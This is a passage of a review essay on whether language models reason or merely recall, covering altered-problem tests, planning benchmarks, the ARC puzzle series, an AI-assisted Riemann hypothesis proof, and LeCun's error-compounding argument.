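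A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they report that o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. The gap returned on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". o1 was also still much more accurate when the answer was likely, and its accuracy on ciphers fell from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. It tended to write longer working for unlikely answers too. Training for reasoning therefore fixed most of what looked like recall but much less of the tendency to guess from context.

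### Sam and the bag of popcorn

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, may have emerged spontaneously in language models. Psychologists often test children for it with a story about a false belief. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. A child who understands that Sam's beliefs can differ from the facts will say she expects chocolate. Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old.

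Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes to the stories that should reverse the answer. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. Ullman argued that researchers should start out sceptical about such abilities, and that failures like this should count for more than a high average score.

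That rule is sensible when the claim is that a model has a general ability, which should extend to transparent bags. But an altered story may also test something else. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time and found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes later work in which stating such implications outright removed many of the errors. This suggests that the models often failed because they missed what transparency implies, not because they couldn't reason about Sam's beliefs. That is only a partial defence, because predicting what people will think requires understanding both their surroundings and their minds.

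Kosinski adopted a much stricter test in the version he published in 2024. Each of the 40 tasks consisted of eight stories, including some in which the character's belief is true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. Ullman was evidently right that GPT-3.5's original result was mostly an illusion. GPT-4 did far better, but the review reports that it too could pass a classic story and then fail a reworded one.

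### "GPT-4 Can't Reason"

The most sweeping claim came from Konstantine Arkoudas, a computer scientist at the company Dyania Health, whose paper *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) concluded that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning". He gave it 21 problems, most of which he had made up. He disguised the others, such as a well-known psychological puzzle about turning over cards, so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognise them. He then read its explanations closely and pointed out its mistakes to see how it would respond. By his account, it solved none of the 21 problems.

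One problem was about a woman called Mable, whose heart rate was 75 at 9 a.m. and whose blood pressure was 120/80 at 7 p.m. She died at 11 p.m., and the question was whether she was alive at noon. GPT-4 answered that it was impossible to say for certain, but she must have been, since she was alive both before and after noon.

Another problem described a stack of five blocks in which the second from the top is green and the fourth is not. The question was whether a green block must sit directly on top of one that is not green. The answer is yes, whatever the colour of the third block, which the problem does not give. If the third block is green, it sits on the fourth, which is not green. If it isn't, the green second block sits on it. GPT-4 failed to give this short proof.

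Arkoudas read GPT-4's explanations as well as its answers, which was a strength of his method because a model can get a yes-or-no question right for a bad reason. But he did not test a familiar version of each problem, so his method cannot show whether GPT-4 failed the blocks problem because it was unfamiliar or because the model is generally weak at considering cases. He also chose the problems himself, and 21 failures are far too few to establish a total incapacity. GPT-4 scored 83% on arguments with absurd premises in Wu and colleagues' test, which is hard to reconcile with Arkoudas's claim that it is "utterly" incapable of reasoning.

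Arkoudas anticipated the reply that people make mistakes too. He wrote that if a person consistently made these particular mistakes, he would conclude that the person could not reason, and would attribute any impressive answers to memorisation or cheating. That inference is reasonable for people, because someone who has some basic logical abilities usually has the others, but it is much less safe for GPT-4. Critics of the exam scores complained that passing a bar exam does not imply the same abilities in a machine as in a person, and the same caution should apply when a machine fails at something easy.

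Arkoudas thought that language models build genuine abstractions, and he did not defend the parrot metaphor. He thought the way to settle whether a given system could reason was to test it. But he found it implausible that any system built on a language model would reason as well as an average engineer.

### Kiwis and school arithmetic

Altered problems got far more public attention in October 2024, when Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published "GSM-Symbolic". They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. A model that had memorised the original answers should do worse on the new versions.

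Most of the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested scored lower on problems with new names and numbers, but the drop for the best ones was tiny. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the old and the new problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized how much each model's score varied among the 50 sets of new problems. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors replied in 2025 that chance would produce much of this variation. If a model has a probability p of solving each problem, its score on n problems has a standard deviation of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.95 and n = 100, that is 2.2 percentage points, and GPT-4o's scores varied by slightly less than this. So the tests with new names and numbers are weak evidence of recall in the strongest models of 2024.

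The study's stronger evidence came from problems with an added remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, whatever their size, but some models subtracted the five. On problems of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63%, and the accuracy of o1-preview, an early version of o1, fell from 95% to 77%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

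That may be right, but a more charitable explanation is that school word problems almost always use every number they mention, so a reader could reasonably guess that the teacher means the five small kiwis to matter. Freda Shi and colleagues had found in 2023 that telling models to ignore irrelevant information reduced such errors.

Researchers have since tested reasoning models on altered problems. In "MATH-Perturb" (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked, and o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. Some of this fall must be because the new problems are harder. "Putnam-AXIOM" (2025) is less affected by this, because it changes only the constants and variable names in problems from a university mathematics competition. o1-preview solved 42% of the originals but only about 22% of the matching variations,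 which is a much clearer sign of memorisation than any result from the school problems.

Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, tried a different alteration on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. They moved the correct answers to multiple-choice questions among positions A, B, C and D. A model that has worked out the answer should choose it in any position. From the changes in accuracy, they estimated how much the model reasoned, memorised or guessed, and concluded that its apparent success often involved a mixture of the three. These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, though, and a preference for option A is not evidence that the model had seen the question before.

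Qwen with reasoning did far better than GPT-4o at translating between invented languages in Zimmerman and colleagues' tests. This fits the results for o1. Later models still do worse on some unfamiliar problems, but they now do well on many.

### Do people do better?

Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, but that wouldn't mean they cannot reason. If their scores fell as much as GPT-4's, the altered problems would prove very little about whether GPT-4 can reason. Wu and colleagues considered this objection and guessed that people would manage given enough time, but their paper reports no test of people on the same problems.

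Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested both people and GPT models on letter puzzles in a 2024 study. If "abcd" changes to "abce", what should "ijkl" change to? The natural answer is "ijkm", since the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order above the puzzle and asked the same sort of question. People did about as well as before, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

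Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in a list, which language models are bad at for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. This is a fair answer to the charge that GPT-4 could not see the analogy, but a weaker one to the recall hypothesis, because GPT-4 had needed no such help with the ordinary alphabet.

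On other tasks, people fail in much the same way as models. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that both are worse at judging an argument when its logic conflicts with common sense. Irrelevant numbers also mislead people. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary school children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 children, 76 used the numbers to work out an age.

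The tests with kiwis and absurd premises are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 lacked something people have. The tests with ciphers and shuffled alphabets are much better evidence. It is hard to imagine a person who can usually shift letters by one or three places but almost never by two.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A critic can suspect that any altered problem is very similar to something in the training data. Unsolved mathematical problems largely remove this doubt, because nobody has written down an answer for a model to recall. In 2023, Bubeck listed proving new theorems among the things GPT-4 could not do.

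AI systems did this repeatedly in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, noted that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In October, OpenAI released 377 more results. Most of these came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

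The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It implies that the number of primes up to n never differs by much more than √n from the number expected if each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's language model (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean.

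The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

Claude cannot have recalled this proof, because no proof existed before it. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had a 940-page draft, which became public on the same day. But as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Masullo was taking a different approach and considers his draft far from ready. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that this case matters more than earlier ones because the Riemann hypothesis was the problem that people had most often named in advance. Until then, people could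 reasonably ask whether AI was just solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people had misread it. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and that the two had relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

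The point about guidance has some merit. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. But he also credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and guidance does not explain the October results that came from a single prompt.

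The comparison with brute force is less convincing. A proof checker only rejects wrong steps, and there are far too many possible steps for a system to find a long proof by trying them blindly. Marcus's argument is stronger for other fields, which often have nothing like Lean to catch mistakes. In a post with the deliberately ironic title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) observes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. Current systems evidently still make reasoning errors when nothing checks their work.

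Claude's argument used a great deal of existing mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But mathematicians also build new proofs largely from old results. A defender of the recall hypothesis could count finding a new combination as recall, but then most human mathematics is recall too, and the hypothesis no longer predicts any failures. The version that does predict failures is false of the best current systems, at least in mathematics. These systems may still share o1's tendency to favor likely answers, since a system that can prove a hard theorem can still misread an unusual cipher.

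Claude's proofs in 2026 don't change GPT-4's scores from 2023, since Claude had been trained in reasoning and had a proof checker. They do count against the stronger view that any system built on next-token prediction can only repeat variations on its training text. The recall hypothesis predicted well which problems GPT-4 would get wrong, but it was a poor explanation of everything GPT-4 got right. The 16 worked examples in base 9 suggest that some of its failures came from not applying a method it had largely learned. It is unclear how often this happened, because the tests measured only GPT-4's answers.

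## Planning and abstract puzzles from 2023 to 2026

Researchers ran most of the tests with altered problems on only one generation of models. They have repeated two other kinds of test on each new generation, so those scores show how models have changed over time. Kambhampati's group tests whether models can plan, mostly with problems about toy blocks. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a collection of visual puzzles called ARC, and Mitchell's group built an easier set in the same format. Skeptics made or championed all of these tests, so AI companies can't be accused of choosing them to make their products look good.

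### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is a standard exercise in automated planning. A hand moves blocks one at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose A and B are on the table, C is on A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner has to build the tower from the bottom, by moving C to the table, then putting B on C, then A on B. If it puts A on B right after moving C, it can't move B onto C without taking A off again.

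Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with a different vocabulary. "The hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "A is on B" becomes "A craves B", and the four actions become attack, succumb, overcome and feast. The prompt still explains when each action is possible and what it changes, so a solver needs no knowledge of blocks. The table gives the shortest plan in both versions.

| Step | Plain version | Disguised version |
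|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 34% of the plain problems and 4% of those disguised with different names. Without an example, it solved 210 plain problems and one disguised problem. Changing the names makes no difference to a conventional planning program. Of 50 people who each tried a plain problem, 39 solved it.

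The researchers did not try the disguised problems on people, and some of those 39 might well have failed them. But Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that GPT-4 solved only 10% even when given a complete key for turning the disguised terms back into blocks. Language models are good at translating between vocabularies, so if GPT-4 had a working method for Blocksworld, the key should have brought it much closer to its score on the plain version.

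### Retrieval and an outside checker

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, concluded that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". On his account, a model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, so it cannot reliably reproduce a stored plan, let alone work out a new one. He distinguished knowledge of the actions a plan might need from the ability to combine them without one interfering with another. Models contain a great deal of knowledge about the actions. They can write a plausible wedding plan, for example, because people rarely check such a plan for steps that interfere with each other, whereas in Blocksworld a program checks every step.

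He also argued from how the models work. A language model like GPT-4 does roughly the same amount of computing for each token, whether the question is trivial or extremely hard. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, inferred that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". This is a good argument about answers that a model gives immediately, but it is much weaker when the model writes out its working, because a thousand tokens involve about a thousand times as much computing as one. In 2023 this objection was mostly theoretical. Telling GPT-4 to track the position of the blocks as it went raised its score only from 34% to 36% on plain problems, and from 4% to 9% on disguised ones.

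Kambhampati thought language models could help with planning. His group proposed pairing a model with an external checking program, an arrangement they called LLM-Modulo. The model suggests a plan, and the checker uses the puzzle's rules to find mistakes, such as an attempt to lift a block with another on top. The model then tries again. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this procedure on 50 plain problems that GPT-4 had failed, and it produced correct plans for 41 of them within 15 rounds. On 50 disguised problems, it produced correct plans for only five.

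Some of the improvement probably came from having more attempts. In a 2023 study of graph colouring, in which neighbouring points must have different colours, Kaya Stechly and two colleagues in the same group found that the content of the criticism hardly mattered. The checker helped mainly by identifying a correct answer when GPT-4 happened to produce one. GPT-4 was bad at checking its own answers, and asking it to criticise them made its results worse because it rejected correct colourings.

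The proposal has held up well. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis using a pairing of this kind, with Lean as the checker.

### Longer problems and "The Illusion of Thinking"

When OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, Kambhampati's group tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The group worried that o1 might have seen their disguise during training, so they made another from random strings of letters and digits. o1 solved 37.3% of those problems. The group accepted that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner" and a different kind of system from its predecessors.

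They then made the test harder. On plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks that needed at least 20 steps, o1's score fell to 24%. They also gave it 100 problems that had no solution, and it correctly identified 27 of them. For 54 others it produced a full plan anyway, sometimes with a strange justification, such as that A was on C because A was on B and B was on C. Running o1 cost about $42 for 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a longer study by the same group, recommended using o1 in place of older models as the generator in LLM-Modulo, because its guesses were much better but still fallible.

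"The Illusion of Thinking", an Apple study that Parshin Shojaee and colleagues published in June 2025, made the decline with length famous. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that the researchers could make steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four, the player moves a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

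The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length. The models that did not reason at length did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, but its accuracy collapsed at around eight and was zero by ten. Two details suggested that the length of the task was not the only problem. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. And when the researchers put the correct procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy collapsed at about the same point.

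Critics of the study replied within days. Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" with Claude Opus as his co-author. He argued that the models ran out of room to list the moves, and that some of them wrote that they were stopping to save space. If a move takes about ten tokens, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens, well within Apple's limit of 64,000. The list would exceed that limit from about 13 discs upwards. The limit therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not the first failures on smaller ones, unless the models cut their answers short before reaching it.

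Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to print the solution for 15 discs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program appears in many textbooks.

His best objection concerned another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs with the boat Apple specified, so Apple was plainly wrong to count the models' failures there as failures of reasoning. This mistake does not affect the puzzle with three pairs, which is possible and which Claude also failed.

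Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain repeated both experiments in July 2025. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to remove the problem of output length, but the models still struggled at around eight discs. When they used only River Crossing puzzles that could be solved, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. So Apple's Tower of Hanoi results had shown a real weakness in the models, but River Crossing was largely a bad test.

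Language models have since become better at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The problems covered eight areas, including Blocksworld, deliveries and the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, and the hardest Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models had to write complete plans without tools, and a separate program checked each plan. The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planning program that won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

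| System | Plain problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 wrote one correct 1,729-step plan for a problem about a lift collecting passengers. The plan is longer than the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, although moving passengers is more repetitive and gives a planner fewer chances to make mistakes.

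The disguise here consisted of random strings, but Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight areas from their structure. For instance, it worked out that a problem about pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban. Recognition is a poor explanation of its score, even though it might have let Gemini use prior knowledge of those puzzles. With the disguise, Gemini solved only seven fewer problems in the four areas it recognised and seven fewer in the other four.

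The original, easier problems now leave little room for improvement. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a small and inexpensive model, solved about 97% of four sets of problems from the Kambhampati group's collection, two of which were disguised. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the sets as part of a system that first translated each problem into a formal planning language, but it did much worse alone. So Kambhampati's advice about outside help still has some value, even though his explanation of why models need it no longer fits the best models. Conventional planners also remain far cheaper to run and are better at finding the shortest plan, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require models to find.

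### Rules from a few examples

Chollet introduced ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), before GPT-3 existed. He argued that skill at a task is a bad measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. Such a test has to use tasks that the system could not have practised.

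An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid and get every square right. In a simple puzzle, the rule might be to turn the tallest of several grey bars blue. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules draw on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

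A correct answer to one of Chollet's puzzles is hard to interpret, because a solver might get a puzzle about symmetry right without having much grasp of symmetry. In 2023 Arsenii Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell therefore published ConceptARC, which has ten deliberately easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each puzzle has three test grids. Anyone who understands the difference between inside and outside should solve nearly all the puzzles about it.

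People solved 91% of the ConceptARC puzzles, and GPT-4, which received the grids as rows of numbers, solved about a fifth. Mitchell and two colleagues then repeated the test with fuller instructions and a worked example, and GPT-4 reached 33%. To make the comparison with people, who had seen pictures, fairer, the researchers also showed pictures of the simplest puzzles to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V solved about a quarter of them, while GPT-4 solved about two-thirds from text and people solved 95%. GPT-4V may have failed mostly because it misread the images, so its score is weak evidence about abstraction. GPT-4's scores on text are better evidence, and they fit Mitchell's view that it had only a patchy grasp of these concepts.

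### o3 and what it cost

Progress on ARC was slow for five years. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Programs written specifically for the puzzles did better. The best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year, according to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation Chollet co-founded to run competitions on the puzzles.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a preview of o3, its next reasoning model after o1, had scored 75.7% on a set of 100 ARC puzzles that were not public. A second version used 172 times as much computing and scored 87.5%. The first version cost about $20 a puzzle, so the second would have cost about $3,400 if the price rose in proportion. Chollet estimated that a person would do a puzzle for about $5. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of ARC's public training set. The rules allowed this, but it makes the result weaker evidence of learning from scratch.

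Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. The cost is a fair complaint under his definition of intelligence, which is about efficiency, but it is not a good reason to doubt that o3 solved the puzzles by working out their rules.

Claas Beger and others in Mitchell's group (2025) gave ConceptARC to o3 and other reasoning models and asked them to draw the grid and state the rule they had used. A rule can fit all the examples without being the one the designer had in mind. In the puzzle about grey bars, "colour the bar with the most squares" gives the same answers as "colour the tallest bar" until a short, wide bar appears. When the grids were given as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on such shortcuts much more often than people's rules did.

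This is good evidence that accuracy alone overstated how well these models had grasped the intended concepts, though the rule a model writes down may not be the one that produced its grid. When the study used pictures, the models often stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, so accuracy understated their grasp of the concepts.

### New versions of ARC

ARC Prize has since released two more versions and now calls the original ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but uses puzzles that combine several rules or apply them differently depending on context. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is.

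| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 96% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, early 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 3% (o3, 2025) | 91% (winning competition entry, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best model at launch, March 2026) | 81% or 100%, depending on the set-up (December 2026) |

The Gemini score comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the puzzles, which also reports that the same model scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The December scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The competition limits how much computing an entry can use. A year earlier, the best entry had scored only 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle according to ARC Prize (2025).

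*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that when a player takes more actions than the human benchmark to finish a level, its score is the benchmark divided by its own action count, squared. If the benchmark is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a model finished slowly, though in many games the models of early 2026 did not finish at all.

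The software used to run a model on a test matters even more. In July 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, listed the best official score as 7.78%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software discarded the model's reasoning between moves. When GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This raised scores on the public games to about 99% without changing the models.

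OpenAI's objection seems right, since a person playing a new game does not forget after every move why they made it. ARC Prize now reports scores with and without the model's earlier reasoning kept. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives that model 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking events. Retrieval does not easily explain this, and it resembles the explicit model of a situation that Marcus thought GPT-4 would lack. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with its reasoning kept and 70.3% without, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard rules with 81.2%.

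### Flawed tests and moving objections

Each time models caught up, the people who ran these tests made harder ones. Enthusiasts call this moving the goalposts, and sometimes they are right, but a new version can also show that the old one did not measure what people thought it did.

ARC-AGI-2 was needed mostly because the original test was flawed. ARC Prize found that entries to a 2020 competition, most of which searched blindly through combinations of simple operations, had together solved about half of the original hidden puzzles. Blind search should not work that well on a test of abstraction. The new version kept the same format and was meant to measure the same ability, yet the public o3 model scored about 3% on it, while the o3 preview had scored about 76% on the original. These were different models, but the public one had scored about 50% on the old puzzles, so most of the drop remains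 when the same model is compared on both tests. If o3 had acquired a general ability to infer rules, that ability should have carried over better.

ARC-AGI-2 may have had flaws as well. According to *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's own review, some models used the right colours for ARC's number codes without being told which number stood for which colour. They had evidently trained on a lot of ARC data. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, smaller than GPT-2, that someone trained from scratch and that scored 36% on the public leaderboard. Specialised practice can clearly help a system somewhat on puzzles that Chollet wanted to be immune to it.

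ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration and finding a goal, which the earlier versions weren't meant to measure. A low score on it in March 2026 was therefore no evidence that models had failed to infer rules from examples in 2025, and anyone who used it that way had changed the objection. The distinction between the original objection and a new one also applies to Kambhampati's tests of o1. Replacing the disguise with random strings dealt with a possible leak into the training data. Adding longer and unsolvable problems was a reasonable test of how far the ability went. But the complaints about cost and the lack of guarantees were new, and a high cost doesn't show that a model can't plan.

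Chollet has a principled answer to the charge of moving the goalposts. He said in 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, the ARC-AGI series should change as AI improves, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". His answer depends on the tasks being easy for people, and ARC Prize has used a generous standard for this. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle qualified if at least two people, typically out of nine or ten who tried, solved it within two attempts. Every puzzle is therefore solvable by some people, but an ordinary person would not score 100%.

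The next version may weaken the answer further. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, wants it to test whether systems can create genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely do that on demand. If they also find the new tasks hard, a low score will no longer show that AI lacks an ability ordinary people have.

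## Compounding errors and false statements

The models of 2024 and early 2025 often failed long puzzles even when they could solve shorter versions. LeCun had already given a reason to expect this from any autoregressive system, meaning one that writes one token at a time. He presented it at a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

### LeCun's formula

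Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate per token, e, is 0.01, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance halves roughly every 70 tokens at this error rate, or every 700 tokens if e is 0.001. LeCun accepted that training could make e smaller but thought it could never make e zero, so a long enough answer would almost certainly go wrong.

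He still held this view two and a half years later. PPC Land reports that he showed the formula again at a New York University seminar on 10 September 2025 and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on a slide.

The algebra is correct, but it depends on two assumptions: that errors are independent, with the same risk at every token whatever came before, and that nothing written later can repair an error. LeCun's slide states the independence assumption, and in his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast he called it "a very strong assumption".

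### When errors are not independent

Errors that come in clusters spoil fewer answers than errors spread evenly. Suppose 1% of a model's tokens are wrong, but all the wrong ones are in one answer out of ten. The other nine are then entirely correct, however long they are. Something like this could easily happen if a model makes many mistakes on subjects it has little information about and few on others.

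Tokens also differ in how likely they are to ruin an answer. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model could plausibly get the last word wrong, but it will hardly ever get "of" wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide an answer into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on facts, and n − k others:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

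Here e_key and e_non are the error rates of key and non-key tokens. If only 20 of 1,000 tokens can be wrong, each with a 1% chance of error, the answer is correct with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%.

This is a big improvement on 0.004%, but most of it comes from assuming that the other 980 tokens are safe, which reduces the expected number of errors from ten to 0.2. If the same ten expected errors all fell on the 20 key tokens, each key token would have a 50% chance of being wrong, and the whole answer would be right about once in a million attempts. So having few risky tokens doesn't help unless the total risk is also small.

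The model also works only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement showing that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays constant, a 10,000-token answer has 900 key tokens and about a 0.01% chance of being right, so accuracy still decays exponentially, but more slowly. If k instead grows with the square root of the length, the same answer has 100 key tokens and a 37% chance. They suggest that k may even stop growing, because a long argument might rest on a limited number of decisions. That is plausible for some essays, but less so for a long computer program. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their formula shows only that LeCun's conclusion doesn't have to follow.

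They also point out that sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer raised scores on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, by 17.9 percentage points. They regard this as evidence against independent errors, but voting can also compensate for independent errors. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong attempts all reach different answers, the right answer will usually get the most votes.

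### When a model can repair its mistakes

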